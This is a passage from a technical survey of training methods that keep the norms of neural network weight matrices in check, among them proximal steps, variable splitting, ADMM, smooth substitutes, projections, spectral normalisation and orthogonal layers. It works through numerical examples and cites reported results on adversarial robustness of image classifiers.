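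With a separate weight for each entry, the proximal step for the spectral norm loses its closed form. Clipping relied on a distance that does not change under rotation, but the weighted distance does, so the solution generally no longer has the singular vectors of $Z$. The plain Euclidean norm of a group of weights has a similar problem. *Structured Sparsity Inducing Adaptive Optimizers for Deep Learning (2021)* can only approximate the weighted proximal step for this norm, which makes the whole method inexact.

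An inner proximal gradient loop can solve the weighted spectral problem, but it needs one singular value decomposition per iteration and slows down as the ratio between the largest and smallest $d_i$ grows. It is usually more practical to use a single $d$ for all the weights of a penalised layer, in both the gradient step and the proximal step, and to clip the singular values with an allowance of $\eta\lambda/d$. This gives up Adam's per-weight adaptation within the layer but keeps the correct solution.

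Prox-SGD, an earlier method, can lose the exact structure that a proximal step produces, because it solves a proximal problem without the learning rate and then moves only part of the way towards the solution. Yun and colleagues point out that a weight the proximal problem sets to zero may therefore never reach zero. The same partial move would leave singular values close together but not equal. In experiments by Yun and colleagues, which include training a sparse version of the image classifier VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, proximal updates did better than subgradient ones, but the regularisers were meant to remove or round weights, not to limit norms. Their theorem also requires the momentum parameter, which sets how much past gradients count, to decay exponentially during training, whereas common practice keeps it constant, often at 0.9.

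The 2026 analysis by Zhu and Huang allows constant momentum, but only with exact gradients, a smooth loss and a convex regulariser, which excludes the 1-path-norm. They show that the squared distance from zero to the subdifferential, at the best of $N$ rounds, is of order $1/N$. The constant shows what Adam's scaling can cost. Without momentum and at the largest permitted step size, it is

$$4L\left(\frac{M^2}{m^2}+1\right),$$

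where $m$ and $M$ are the smallest and largest scaling factors and $L$ says how fast the gradient of the loss can change. A ratio $M/m$ of 100 makes the bound about 5,000 times as large as equal scaling would. The permitted step size is $m/L$, and a momentum of 0.9 reduces it by a further factor of 19. These are worst-case figures, and real runs may do much better. Zhu and Huang tested the method on sparse regression, image denoising and a problem in elasticity, so how it behaves on neural networks remains open.

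All these methods rely on a proximal step that is quick to compute. The non-smooth penalties on $W^\top W-I$ lack such a step because they apply a norm to a quadratic function of the weights. Training with them therefore requires separating the norm from the quadratic.

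## Splitting the variables and tightening the penalty gradually

With a single positive weight, a proximal step can handle the quadratic inside a non-smooth Parseval penalty without much difficulty. For $|w^2-1|$ with $\eta\lambda=0.05$, the step divides values above 1.1 by 1.1, divides values below 0.9 by 0.9, and sets everything in between to 1.

When $W$ is a matrix, each column affects many entries of $W^\top W-I$, so rotating a column to make it perpendicular to one neighbour changes its angle to all the others. For a layer with 500 columns, the proximal step for the entrywise sum would have to determine which of 125,250 distinct entries become exactly zero, and no simple formula does this. SRIP is easier because it depends only on the singular values of $W$. Its proximal step moves them into an interval around 1, but finding them takes a full singular value decomposition.

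Variable splitting separates the norm from the quadratic. It gives $W^\top W-I$ its own copy $Y$, applies the norm to the copy, and penalises the difference between copy and original. For the entrywise sum, training then minimises

$$f(W)+\lambda\sum_{ij}|Y_{ij}|+\frac1{2\alpha}\,\|Y-(W^\top W-I)\|_F^2$$

over both $W$ and $Y$, where $f$ is the data loss. The smaller the coupling parameter $\alpha$, the more closely $Y$ has to follow $W^\top W-I$.

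With $W$ fixed, the best $Y$ comes from applying a soft threshold of $\alpha\lambda$ to each entry of $W^\top W-I$. With $Y$ fixed, the coupling term is a polynomial in the weights, and its gradient is $\tfrac2\alpha W(W^\top W-I-Y)$. Take the matrix from the comparison of penalties, with $\lambda=0.2$ and $\alpha=1$:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^\top W-I=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\2&7\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}0&1.8\\1.8&6.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

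The gradient of the coupling term is then $\begin{pmatrix}0.8&1.2\\0.8&0.8\end{pmatrix}$, which is also a subgradient of the original penalty $0.2\sum_{ij}|(W^\top W-I)_{ij}|$ at this point. Halving $\alpha$ halves the difference between $Y$ and $W^\top W-I$ but doubles the factor multiplying it, so the gradient stays the same.

### The algorithm as published for sparse autoencoders

Amini and Ghaemmaghami (2018), in *Sparse Autoencoders Using Non-smooth Regularization*, used this splitting to train autoencoders, which are networks that turn each input into a list of numbers, called a code, and then reconstruct the input from the code. To make the codes sparse, with most entries close to zero, they penalised the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The codes are a nonlinear function of the weights, which again rules out a simple proximal step.

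Their objective for $N$ training images adds up the reconstruction error, weight decay, and

$$\frac\beta N\sum_{ij}|Y_{ij}|+\frac1{2\alpha}\|Y-Z\|_F^2,$$

where $Z$ contains the codes of all the images and $\beta$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty. The algorithm starts with a large $\alpha$ and repeats three steps:

1. Compute $Y$ by applying a soft threshold of $\alpha\beta/N$ to the codes.
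2. Take one gradient step on the weights, with $Y$ fixed.
3. After enough rounds of these two steps, multiply $\alpha$ by a fixed factor and continue from the current weights.

Multiplying $\alpha$ by about 0.6 each time gave acceptable results, and nine such reductions make it a hundred times smaller. An approximate solution for each $\alpha$ is enough, since it only serves as the starting point for the next.

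While $\alpha$ is large, the coupling is weak and the autoencoder trains almost as if it had no sparsity penalty. As $\alpha$ falls, the codes become sparser, and on handwritten digits the hidden units detect features that cover smaller regions of the image.

Amini and Ghaemmaghami compared the method with other autoencoders on MNIST (handwritten digits), NORB (photographs of toys) and SVHN (house numbers). Among the regularised autoencoders in their plots, it had the lowest reconstruction error and the sparsest codes on MNIST and SVHN. On NORB its codes were much sparser than the others, but its reconstruction error was not the lowest. They also used each autoencoder to set the starting weights of a classifier, which they then trained in the usual way. Three of the resulting accuracies, in percent, were:

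| Autoencoder used for the starting weights | MNIST | NORB | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth approximation of the absolute value | 97.77 | 85.19 | 80.82 |
| Divergence penalty with non-negative weights | 97.98 | 86.68 | 81.22 |
| Absolute value with splitting | 98.05 | 86.85 | 81.36 |

The lead over the second row is about the size of the standard deviations, which were 0.06, 0.24 and 0.15 points for the split method. The lead over the first row is clearer, and that comparison bears more directly on smoothness, but the methods also differ in other ways. Amini and Ghaemmaghami credit the improvement to the gradual increase in sparsity, and one could also tighten a smooth penalty gradually.

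The codes come from logistic units, whose outputs lie strictly between 0 and 1, so only the copy $Y$ has entries that are exactly zero.

### A fixed $\alpha$ rounds off the kink

The same thing happens with the one-weight problem $\tfrac12(w-1.3)^2+0.2\,|w^2-1|$, whose minimum is exactly at $w=1$. After splitting, the objective is

$$\tfrac12(w-1.3)^2+0.2\,|y|+\frac1{2\alpha}(w^2-1-y)^2 .$$

The iteration starts at $w=1.3$ with $\alpha=1$ and a step size of 0.1. Then $w^2-1=0.69$, soft-thresholding at 0.2 gives $y=0.49$, and the gradient step moves $w$ to 1.248. After six steps $w$ is 1.079, and $w^2-1=0.164$ is below the threshold, so $y$ becomes exactly zero. But $w$ stops short of 1 and settles at 1.056, where the gradients of the coupling term and the loss cancel.

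To see why, write $u=w^2-1$ and minimise over $y$ for any given $w$. The last two terms of the objective then become

$$H_\alpha(u)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{u^2}{2\alpha} & \text{if } |u|\le\alpha\lambda,\\[2mm] \lambda|u|-\dfrac{\alpha\lambda^2}2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is a Huber function, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. It has no kink, because both pieces have slope $\lambda$ where they meet. A gradient step on the weights right after an exact update of $Y$ is the same as a gradient step on the data loss plus this function. In this basic form, the algorithm is therefore ordinary gradient descent with a smoothed penalty, where the smoothing is reduced in stages. One can implement it by adding $H_\alpha$ to the loss, without storing $Y$.

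The results for three values of $\alpha$ are:

| $\alpha$ | Threshold for $y$ | Minimum $w$ | Curvature at the minimum | Largest stable step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.056 | 5.7 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.007 | 42 | 0.048 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 1.0007 | 402 | 0.005 |

The minimum approaches 1 as $\alpha$ shrinks, but for any positive $\alpha$ it stays slightly above.

Reducing $\alpha$ is not equivalent to raising the weight of a smooth Parseval penalty, even though $H_\alpha$ is a squared penalty with weight $1/(2\alpha)$ near the target. The two differ when the data loss pulls $w$ strongly away from the target. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac12(w-3)^2$ instead. The absolute penalty is then too weak to hold $w$ at 1, and the minimum is at 2.143. The Huber version has the same minimum for all three values of $\alpha$ in the table, because its slope never exceeds $\lambda$. A squared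 penalty with an ever larger weight would eventually force $w$ to 1, however much accuracy that lost. In a weight matrix, the Huber version can thus make most pairs of columns nearly perpendicular while letting the few that the task needs aligned stay aligned.

The last two columns of the table show why a small $\alpha$ requires small steps. The curvature at the minimum is roughly $4/\alpha$, and gradient descent becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. With a larger step, $w$ jumps back and forth across the rounded section much as it would across a kink.

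With a single weight, a smaller step does not slow convergence, because the steeper curve makes up for it. In a network, the same step size also applies to directions that the penalty does not affect. For example, rotating all the columns of $W$ together leaves $W^\top W$ unchanged, so only the data loss determines the gradient in that direction. If the loss has curvature 1 there, a step size of 0.005 takes about 140 steps to halve the distance to the minimum. A problem with very different curvatures in different directions is called ill-conditioned. Starting with a large $\alpha$ helps because the weights can cover most of the distance while large steps are still possible.

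Even when the copy is all zeros, one still has to compute the spectral norm of $W$ to certify the layer. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\lambda=0.2$, a zero copy shows only that every entry of $W^\top W-I$ is at most 0.002 in absolute value. In a layer with 500 columns, $W$ can then still have a spectral norm of up to 1.41.

### Use for robust convolutional networks

*A new framework to train autoencoders through non-smooth regularization* (Amini, 2019) extends the method from the absolute sum to any regulariser whose proximal step is easy to compute, and proves that the algorithm converges. Only the norm applied to the copy has to meet this condition, so a norm of $W^\top W-I$ can qualify even though it has no simple proximal step as a function of $W$.

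The application to adversarial perturbations followed a year later, when Amini (2020), in *Towards improving robustness of deep neural networks to adversarial perturbations*, proposed two non-smooth regularisers for the convolutional and fully connected layers of an image classifier. They control the network's Lipschitz constant by linking the weights within each layer. Each suits adversarial images with a different signal-to-noise ratio, which is the strength of the image relative to that of the perturbation. The training algorithm again adds complexity gradually. The entrywise sum in the examples above is only an illustration and need not match either regulariser.

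The paper reports better robustness than earlier methods on three benchmark datasets, along with better generalisation. In Amini's thesis, the framework did better than earlier training methods against untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong answer, and about equally well against targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one. An ideal untargeted attack is harder to resist, because the smallest perturbation that produces any wrong answer is never larger than the smallest that produces a chosen one.

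These results support the training method as a whole but do not isolate the effect of non-smoothness. Isolating it would require training a smooth Parseval penalty with the same gradual schedule and comparing it with the non-smooth penalty at equal accuracy on clean images.

### Faster steps through extrapolation

Solving one sub-problem after another for decreasing values of $\alpha$ is slow. In 2022, Amini, Soltanian and colleagues addressed this in *Non-Smooth Regularization*, which also extends the framework from autoencoders to feed-forward networks in general. Their method adds extrapolation: before each gradient step, it moves the weights $\theta$ a little further in the direction of their last change,

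$$\hat\theta_{k-1}=\theta_{k-1}+\omega_k(\theta_{k-1}-\theta_{k-2}),$$

and then takes the step from $\hat\theta_{k-1}$, using the gradient there. In tests on sparse autoencoders and on networks under targeted and untargeted attacks, the new version converged faster than the earlier framework and reached a lower final value of the objective. The abstract claims convergence to a critical point "under mild conditions".

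A later paper with Amini as a co-author shows what such conditions look like. Faramarzi, Haddadi and colleagues (2024), in *Over-fitting Control in Deep Nonlinear Matrix Completion via Gradual Nonsmooth Regularization*, trained networks to fill in missing matrix entries, such as the ratings of films that a user has not seen. They penalised the absolute values of the hidden layers' outputs and the sums of the singular values of the weight matrices, with a separate copy for each. Their proof that the method converges to a critical point relies on the following conditions:

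- The weights have to stay bounded. The algorithm enforces this by clipping every weight to a fixed range. A coupling term on $W^\top W-I$ would need such a limit too, because it grows with the fourth power of the weights, so its curvature has no upper bound.
- The smooth part of the objective must have continuous second derivatives. Networks with tanh units satisfy this, but ReLU networks do not.
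- The objective must have the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, which roughly means that it cannot be too flat near a critical point. Faramarzi and colleagues prove it for their objective. It ensures that the weights approach a single critical point instead of drifting among several.
- The extrapolation weight must satisfy

$$\omega_k\le\frac{\gamma-1}{2(\gamma+1)}\sqrt{\delta_k\,\frac{L_{k-1}}{L_k}},\qquad \gamma>1,\quad 0<\delta_k\le1,$$

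where $L_k$ says how fast the gradient can change in round $k$.

As long as $L_k$ does not fall from one round to the next, $\omega_k$ stays below one half. On a simple quadratic, an extrapolation weight of one half roughly doubles the speed along flat directions. A large acceleration would therefore need larger weights than this proof covers.

The proof also assumes a fixed coupling strength and exact gradients, so it guarantees a critical point of the rounded-off objective. Faramarzi and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, minimisers of this objective approach those of the original problem as the coupling tightens. But that argument does not cover critical points that are not minimisers, and the algorithm may find one of these.

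They also found in their experiments that strong regularisation early in training could prevent the network from fitting the data, while introducing it too late allowed overfitting. The starting value of $\alpha$ and the length of each stage therefore need tuning, as well as $\lambda$.

### A copy of the weights and a running correction

*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) also splits the variables, but copies the weights themselves. It penalises an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, which takes account of the activations and is tighter than the layer-product bound. A value $L$ is a valid bound when a certain matrix built from the weights and $L^2$ has no positive eigenvalues. Finding the smallest such $L^2$ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem with a constraint on eigenvalues. The penalty is non-smooth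 because the smallest valid $L^2$ is a largest eigenvalue, which has kinks where the two largest eigenvalues are equal.

Their method is the alternating direction method of multipliers, or ADMM. The data loss acts on the weights $W$, the Lipschitz bound acts on a copy $\bar W$, and a third quantity $U$ of the same size keeps a running total of their disagreement. Each round has three steps:

1. Update $W$ by gradient descent on $f(W)+\langle U,W-\bar W\rangle+\tfrac\rho2\|W-\bar W\|^2$.
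2. Update $\bar W$ and $L^2$ by solving a semidefinite program that minimises $\lambda L^2-\langle U,\bar W\rangle+\tfrac\rho2\|W-\bar W\|^2$.
3. Add $\rho(W-\bar W)$ to $U$.

Because of $U$, the coupling strength $\rho$ can stay fixed. For example, with the loss $\tfrac12(w-1.3)^2$ again, the constraint $\bar w\le1$ and $\rho=0.25$, the weight would settle at 1.24 without $U$, while its copy stayed at 1. With $U$, $w$ is 1.24 after the first round and 1.192 after the second, and the gap to the copy shrinks by 20% each round. At the end $U$ equals 0.3, which exactly cancels the pull of the loss. The weight and its copy therefore reach agreement without the extreme curvature that a very small $\alpha$ creates.

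A second version of the method fixes $L$ at a chosen value instead of penalising it. The network with weights $\bar W$ then satisfies the bound throughout training, but the one with weights $W$ may not until $W$ and $\bar W$ agree. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to use $\bar W$ and measure that network's accuracy.

Pauli and colleagues compared their regulariser with unregularised training and with weight decay on two tasks. The first was to classify points in the plane into three classes, and for this they chose $\rho$ and $\lambda$ so that their regulariser gave about the same Lipschitz bound as weight decay. The second was MNIST, with images reduced to 14 by 14 pixels and a network with a single hidden layer of 50 tanh units.

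| Training | Accuracy, points in the plane | Bound on $L$ | Accuracy, MNIST | Bound on $L$ | Training time, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regulariser | 88.66% | 242 | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| Weight decay | 86.10% | 69.5 | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| Lipschitz regulariser | 90.56% | 67.2 | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

On MNIST, the regulariser reduced the Lipschitz bound by a factor of 11 and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while weight decay lowered accuracy by 6 points for a similar bound. Training took 45 times as long as without a regulariser. The computation needed to solve the semidefinite program grows roughly with the cube of the number of variables, which rules out large networks. Pauli and colleagues therefore recommend training the network normally first and using ADMM only to refine it. They tested robustness with random noise, not adversarial attacks, so the smaller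 bound is better evidence of worst-case robustness than the noise tests.

The bound depends on a diagonal matrix $T$ with one non-negative number per hidden unit. Optimising $T$ and the weights together would make the second step non-convex, so Pauli and colleagues fix $T$ at a value computed for the pretrained network. The bound remains valid but becomes looser as the weights move away from their pretrained values.

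Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026), in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks*, criticise ADMM training because it has no convergence guarantee and adds settings to tune, such as $\rho$. Pauli and colleagues had left a full convergence analysis open. They argued that each step is unproblematic on its own, since gradient descent almost surely finds a local minimum in the first step and the second is a convex problem with a unique solution. But the sequence can still fail to converge even if each step is solved well. With a non-convex loss, the first step may have several local minima, and a small change in $U$ can move the weights from one to another.

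A barrier also avoids the alternation. *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints* (2022) adds to the loss a logarithmic term that is smooth while the weights stay within the Lipschitz bound and grows without limit as they approach it. The paper used this method to train MNIST classifiers with guaranteed bounds and to train Wasserstein GANs, image generators whose training needs a second network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

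### A convex problem for shallow networks

Yin and Lesage-Landry obtain a guarantee by restricting the problem until it becomes convex. They consider ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a single output. They fix the output weights and choose which hidden units are on for each training example. The network's predictions on the training data are then linear in the remaining weights, so the squared error is convex. Linear inequalities keep the units in the chosen pattern. With $T$ also fixed, the condition for the Lipschitz bound is convex, and a standard solver can find the best solution of the restricted problem.

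The method takes the pattern and output weights from a network trained by other means. That network is an allowed solution, so the solver's result can't have a higher objective value. The algorithm then alternates between recomputing $T$, which tightens the bound for the current weights, and solving the convex problem again. The objective never rises, so its values converge.

They may not converge to the best value for the original problem, because the pattern of which units are on never changes. Consider the network $\max(0,ux)$ with a single weight $u$, which should output 0 at $x=1$ and 1 at $x=-1$. The weight $u=-1$ fits both points. But if training starts at $u=2$, the unit is on at $x=1$ and off at $x=-1$, and keeping this pattern requires $u\ge0$. The best permitted value is then $u=0$, which outputs 0 instead of 1 at $x=-1$.

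Yin and Lesage-Landry tested networks with 100 hidden units on four real regression datasets and a synthetic one. Starting from networks trained with ADMM, the method reduced the regularised objective by 3.7% to 7.5% on average, depending on the dataset. But when they kept only 50 of the 100 patterns, chosen at random, which removes the guarantee, the average objective was 4% higher than with ADMM on the best dataset and more than twice as high on the worst two.

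They also measured prediction error on clean data and under gradient-based attacks of size 0.1 and 0.2. The initial networks were trained with ordinary gradient descent, adversarial training or ADMM. For each combination of dataset and initial network, they checked whether one model had the lowest median error at all three levels. The convex method did in eight combinations, and in the others no model was best at every level. The guarantee applies only to the training objective, so a lower objective value does not necessarily mean less error under attack.

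The method does not yet scale to the image classifiers discussed earlier. Each hidden unit needs one inequality per training example, so training 100 units on MNIST's 60,000 images would require six million inequalities, in addition to the semidefinite constraint. Yin and Lesage-Landry plan to extend the method to deep networks and to let the patterns change during training.

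## Avoiding the non-smooth term: smooth substitutes, projections and built-in bounds

Proximal steps and variable splitting keep the non-smooth term and change the training algorithm. Other methods keep ordinary gradient training and control the norm by replacing the maximum with a smooth function, correcting the weights after each step, or building layers whose norm cannot exceed a limit.

### Smooth substitutes

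Cisse and colleagues don't add the Parseval penalty to the loss. After each gradient step on the data loss, they apply a separate update to every hidden layer:

$$W\leftarrow(1+\beta)W-\beta\,WW^\top W .$$

This update is a gradient step of size $\beta/4$ on the Parseval penalty. It does not change the singular vectors, and it maps each singular value $\sigma$ to $(1+\beta)\sigma-\beta\sigma^3$, which is closer to 1 for small $\beta$. Brau and colleagues point out that $\beta=\tfrac12$ gives Björck orthogonalisation, a classical algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Four iterations take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999.

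Cisse and colleagues used a much smaller $\beta$, 0.0003 for the CIFAR datasets, and only one round per training step. Each round removes 0.06% of a singular value's small deviation from 1, so halving the deviation takes about 1,150 steps, or three passes through the training images. If the data loss meanwhile raises the singular value by 0.0001 per step, the two effects balance at 1.14. Lowering the learning rate shrinks this increase but leaves $\beta$ unchanged. Their schedule cut the learning rate by a factor of 125, which for the same gradient would bring the balance point down to 1.001.

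The update takes two matrix products, which need 17 billion multiplications for a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs. That is about 14 times as many as a forward and backward pass on 100 examples. Cisse and colleagues therefore applied the update to a random 30% of the rows at each step, which reduces the multiplications to 9%. For convolutional layers, the full update added no noticeable overhead.

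In the fully connected Parseval networks, the singular values clustered tightly around 1 but were not exactly 1. With weight decay instead, many were near zero, and the third hidden layer used very few directions, with 0.5% of its dimensions accounting for 99% of the variation in its outputs, compared with 82% of the dimensions in the Parseval network. On clean images, a wide residual network reached 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the Parseval constraints and 95.6% without them. On CIFAR-100, it reached 80.7% with them and 79.7% without. On house numbers, the Parseval network was slightly worse, at 98.1% against 98.4%.

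A smooth substitute for the spectral norm itself has to replace the maximum over singular values. One candidate is the log-sum-exp function,

$$F_t(W)=\frac1t\log\sum_i e^{t\sigma_i},$$

which approaches the largest singular value as $t$ grows. Its gradient pulls on all singular values at once, with weights that add up to 1 and favour the largest. Near a tie, the weights change gradually instead of jumping from one value to the other.

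Consider again the loss $\tfrac12\|W-\mathrm{diag}(2,\,1.9)\|_F^2$ with a penalty of 0.5 times the norm, which has its exact minimum at $\mathrm{diag}(1.7,\,1.7)$. Using $F_t$ as the norm gives:

| $t$ | $F_t$ at singular values 2 and 1.9 | Weights of the two pulls | Largest curvature of $F_t$ | Minimum of the regularised loss | Safe step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.644 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.5 | (1.740, 1.660) | 1.6 |
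| 10 | 2.031 | 0.73, 0.27 | 5 | (1.714, 1.686) | 0.57 |
| 100 | 2.000 | 1.00, 0.00 | 50 | (1.702, 1.698) | 0.077 |

A larger $t$ makes the approximation more accurate, but it also raises the curvature at a tie, which is $t/2$, so the steps have to be smaller. Reducing $\alpha$ in variable splitting has the same effect. The two singular values are never exactly equal at the minimum, however large $t$ is.

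Log-sum-exp requires computing all the singular values, and it still has kinks where one of them is zero, because a singular value behaves like $|x|$ there. Adding $e^{-t\sigma_i}$ to each term of the sum removes these kinks.

The Schatten norm $\bigl(\sum_i\sigma_i^p\bigr)^{1/p}$ avoids both problems when $p$ is even, apart from a kink at $W=0$. With $p=20$ it also gives 2.031 for singular values of 2 and 1.9. If $p$ is a power of 2, one can compute it from matrix products alone. For $p=16$, one forms $W^\top W$, squares it twice, and takes the eighth root of the result's Frobenius norm:

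$$\Bigl(\sum_i\sigma_i^{16}\Bigr)^{1/16}=\bigl\|(W^\top W)^4\bigr\|_F^{1/8}.$$

The successive bounds from Gram iteration are Schatten norms with $p=2$, 4, 8 and so on.

Both substitutes are upper bounds on the spectral norm, so a certificate can use them, but they become loose when many singular values are equal, which penalising the norm tends to cause. With 500 equal singular values, log-sum-exp with $t=10$ overestimates the norm by 0.62, and the Schatten norm with $p=20$ overestimates it by 36%.

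Nenov, Haider and Balazs (2024), in *(Almost) Smooth Sailing*, propose a substitute for a different quantity, the condition number. This is the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. It is discontinuous: for $\mathrm{diag}(1,\epsilon)$ it grows without limit as $\epsilon$ shrinks, and drops to 1 when $\epsilon$ reaches zero. They replace it with

$$r(W)=\tfrac12\sigma_1^2-\frac1{2\nu}\|W\|_F^2,$$

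where $\nu$ is the smaller of the matrix's two dimensions. This is half the gap between the largest squared singular value and the average one. It is zero only when all singular values are equal, so apart from the zero matrix, its minimisers have full rank and a condition number of 1.

The function is differentiable wherever the largest singular value is unique, which holds with probability one for random starting weights. But it reaches its minimum exactly when all the singular values are equal. At $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,1.9)$ the gradient is $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,-0.95)$, and its norm barely shrinks as the singular values get closer together. The function therefore still has the kink that causes trouble for the spectral norm. It also does not limit amplification, since $r$ is zero for $\mathrm{diag}(100,\,100)$.

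In a small network for handwritten digits, a penalty weight of $\lambda=0.1$ reduced the first layer's condition number from 43 to 1.45. Accuracy on clean images fell from 98.4% to 96.8%, while accuracy under strong random noise rose from 71.9% to 74.3%. Accuracy under noise rose to 84.3% with $\lambda=1$ but fell to 62.5% with $\lambda=0.001$, so it did not increase steadily with the penalty.

### Correcting the weights after each step

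A projection enforces a limit instead of penalising large norms. Gouk and colleagues choose a limit $c$ on each layer's operator norm, take an ordinary gradient step, and then rescale any layer that exceeds the limit:

$$W\leftarrow\frac{W}{\max(1,\;\|W\|/c)} .$$

This needs only the norm, not a singular value decomposition. The limit replaces $\lambda$ as the setting to tune. In experiments, the method alone generalised about as well as other leading regularisers, and combining it with them improved accuracy. Lower limits also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy.

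Gouk and colleagues describe their training as a projected gradient method, but they rescale $W$ rather than move it to the nearest matrix within the limit, as a Euclidean projection would. For $W=\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$ and a spectral norm limit of 1, rescaling gives $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.25)$, which halves the second singular value even though it was already within the limit. Euclidean projection clips the singular values at 1 and gives $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.5)$.

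Smaller steps do not remove this error. Let the data loss be $\tfrac12\|W-\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)\|_F^2$, so that the best allowed matrix is $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.5)$. At $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,b)$, a step of size $\eta$ raises the first value to $1+\eta$ and changes the second to $b+\eta(0.5-b)$. Rescaling divides both by $1+\eta$. The second value stops changing only when

$$\frac{b+\eta\,(0.5-b)}{1+\eta}=b,$$

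which gives $b=0.25$ for every $\eta$. Clipping settles at $b=0.5$.

In general, rescaling can stop at the limit only where the gradient of the loss is a negative multiple of $W$, which is also the stopping condition for weight decay. Rescaling therefore acts like weight decay whose strength adjusts separately for each layer until the norm equals the limit. This may be good regularisation, but unlike a spectral norm penalty, it does not preserve the small singular values.

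Clipping the singular values gives the true projection but requires a singular value decomposition. For row sums, the true projection is easy to compute because the limit applies to each row separately. One applies a soft threshold to every row whose sum is too large, choosing the threshold so that the row meets the limit, and leaves the other rows unchanged.

Parseval networks use another projection that takes little computation. An ordinary skip connection adds a block's input to its output, which can double a perturbation even if the block has Lipschitz constant 1. Cisse and colleagues instead take a weighted average of the input and output, with learned non-negative weights that add up to 1, so the constant stays at 1. After each gradient step, they project the weights to the nearest pair that meets these conditions. For example, weights of 0.7 and 0.5 become 0.6 and 0.4.

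### Bounds built into the layer

Spectral normalisation trains an unrestricted matrix $V$ but uses

$$W=\frac{V}{\sigma_1(V)}$$

in the layer, so the layer's spectral norm is always 1. Miyato and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for generative adversarial networks, which train an image generator against a classifier. One round of power iteration per step usually suffices to estimate $\sigma_1(V)$. Because power iteration can underestimate the norm, the layer's true norm can be slightly above 1.

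Unlike Gouk and colleagues' rescaling, the division is part of the network, so the gradient takes it into account. If $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, the gradient with respect to $V$ is

$$\frac1{\sigma_1(V)}\bigl(G-\langle G,W\rangle\,u_1v_1^\top\bigr),$$

where $u_1$ and $v_1$ are the top singular vectors. For the loss with target $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, training now leads to $W=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.5)$, the correct solution under the limit.

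Because this formula contains the matrix $u_1v_1^\top$, the computation still has a kink where the largest singular values tie. For $V=\mathrm{diag}(a,\,2)$, the first entry of $W$ is $a/2$ while $a$ is below 2, and then stays at 1, so its slope jumps from 0.5 to 0 at the tie. With the target $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,1.9)$, the best allowed $W$ is the identity, so the minimum is at such a tie and gradient training jumps around it. Unlike with a penalty, the norm of $W$ stays at 1 while this happens, and only the smaller singular value fluctuates.

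Dividing $V$ by its norm also raises the norm to 1 when it is below 1. If the best weight matrix for a layer is $\mathrm{diag}(0.8,\,0.4)$, the layer still has to use a matrix of norm 1, and later layers have to compensate. Dividing by $\max(1,\,\sigma_1(V))$ allows smaller norms but adds a kink where $\sigma_1(V)=1$.

Orthogonal parametrisations remove the kinks by fixing all the singular values at 1. They compute $W$ from unrestricted parameters $\theta$ by a formula whose result is always orthogonal. Two common ones start from the matrix $A=\theta-\theta^\top$, which changes sign when transposed:

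$$W=\exp(A)=I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\cdots\qquad\text{and}\qquad W=(I+\tfrac12A)(I-\tfrac12A)^{-1}.$$

The second formula is the Cayley transform, in the form that Luo and colleagues give. For a two-by-two matrix $A$ with off-diagonal entries $-1$ and $1$, the exponential rotates vectors by 57.3 degrees and the Cayley transform by 53.1 degrees. Both formulas are smooth, so ordinary gradient training can use them. Neither reaches every orthogonal matrix. The exponential gives all rotations but no reflections, and the Cayley transform also misses rotations by exactly 180 degrees.

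The drawback is that such a layer cannot shrink any direction of its input, unless it has fewer outputs than inputs and discards some directions completely. For the target $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, the best orthogonal matrix is the identity. Yoshida and Miyato wanted to let layers keep small singular values, which this construction rules out.

Almost-orthogonal layers, known as AOL, are less strict. They divide each column of $\theta$ by the square root of the corresponding row sum of $|\theta^\top\theta|$. For the matrix used earlier to compare penalties,

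$$\theta=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad |\theta^\top\theta|=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&8\end{pmatrix},$$

the row sums are 3 and 10, and the result has singular values of 1 and 0.37. This always gives a norm of at most 1, without power iteration. The absolute values bring back kinks, though, wherever two columns are perpendicular.

All these formulas add computation to training, because the network evaluates them in every forward pass and differentiates through them in every backward pass. After training, one can usually compute $W$ once and store it. For convolutions, however, Brau and colleagues explain that applying an orthogonal formula to the whole convolution generally requires working on its Fourier transform, so the layer needs one forward and one inverse transform for every input, even after training. Skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) avoid the transforms by applying a truncated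 exponential series to each input, but this slows every use of the layer.

The optimiser can also keep a layer's weight matrix orthogonal. The matrix starts orthogonal, and each update moves it along the set of orthogonal matrices instead of in a straight line, so the network needs no extra formula to keep it so. Brau and colleagues know of no such update for convolution filters. LipNeXt, a recent image classifier, works around this by combining orthogonal matrices with shifts of the image.

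### Optimisers that take steps of fixed spectral norm

Muon, a 2024 optimiser for the weight matrices of hidden layers, limits the updates instead of the weights. If the averaged gradient has the singular value decomposition $U\Sigma V^\top$, Muon moves the weights by approximately $-\eta\,UV^\top$. All singular values of this update are close to the learning rate $\eta$, so it changes the matrix's output for a unit-length input by at most about $\eta$. Adam changes each entry by roughly $\eta$, so the spectral norm of its update to a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix can range from about $32\,\eta$ to $1{,}000\,\eta$.

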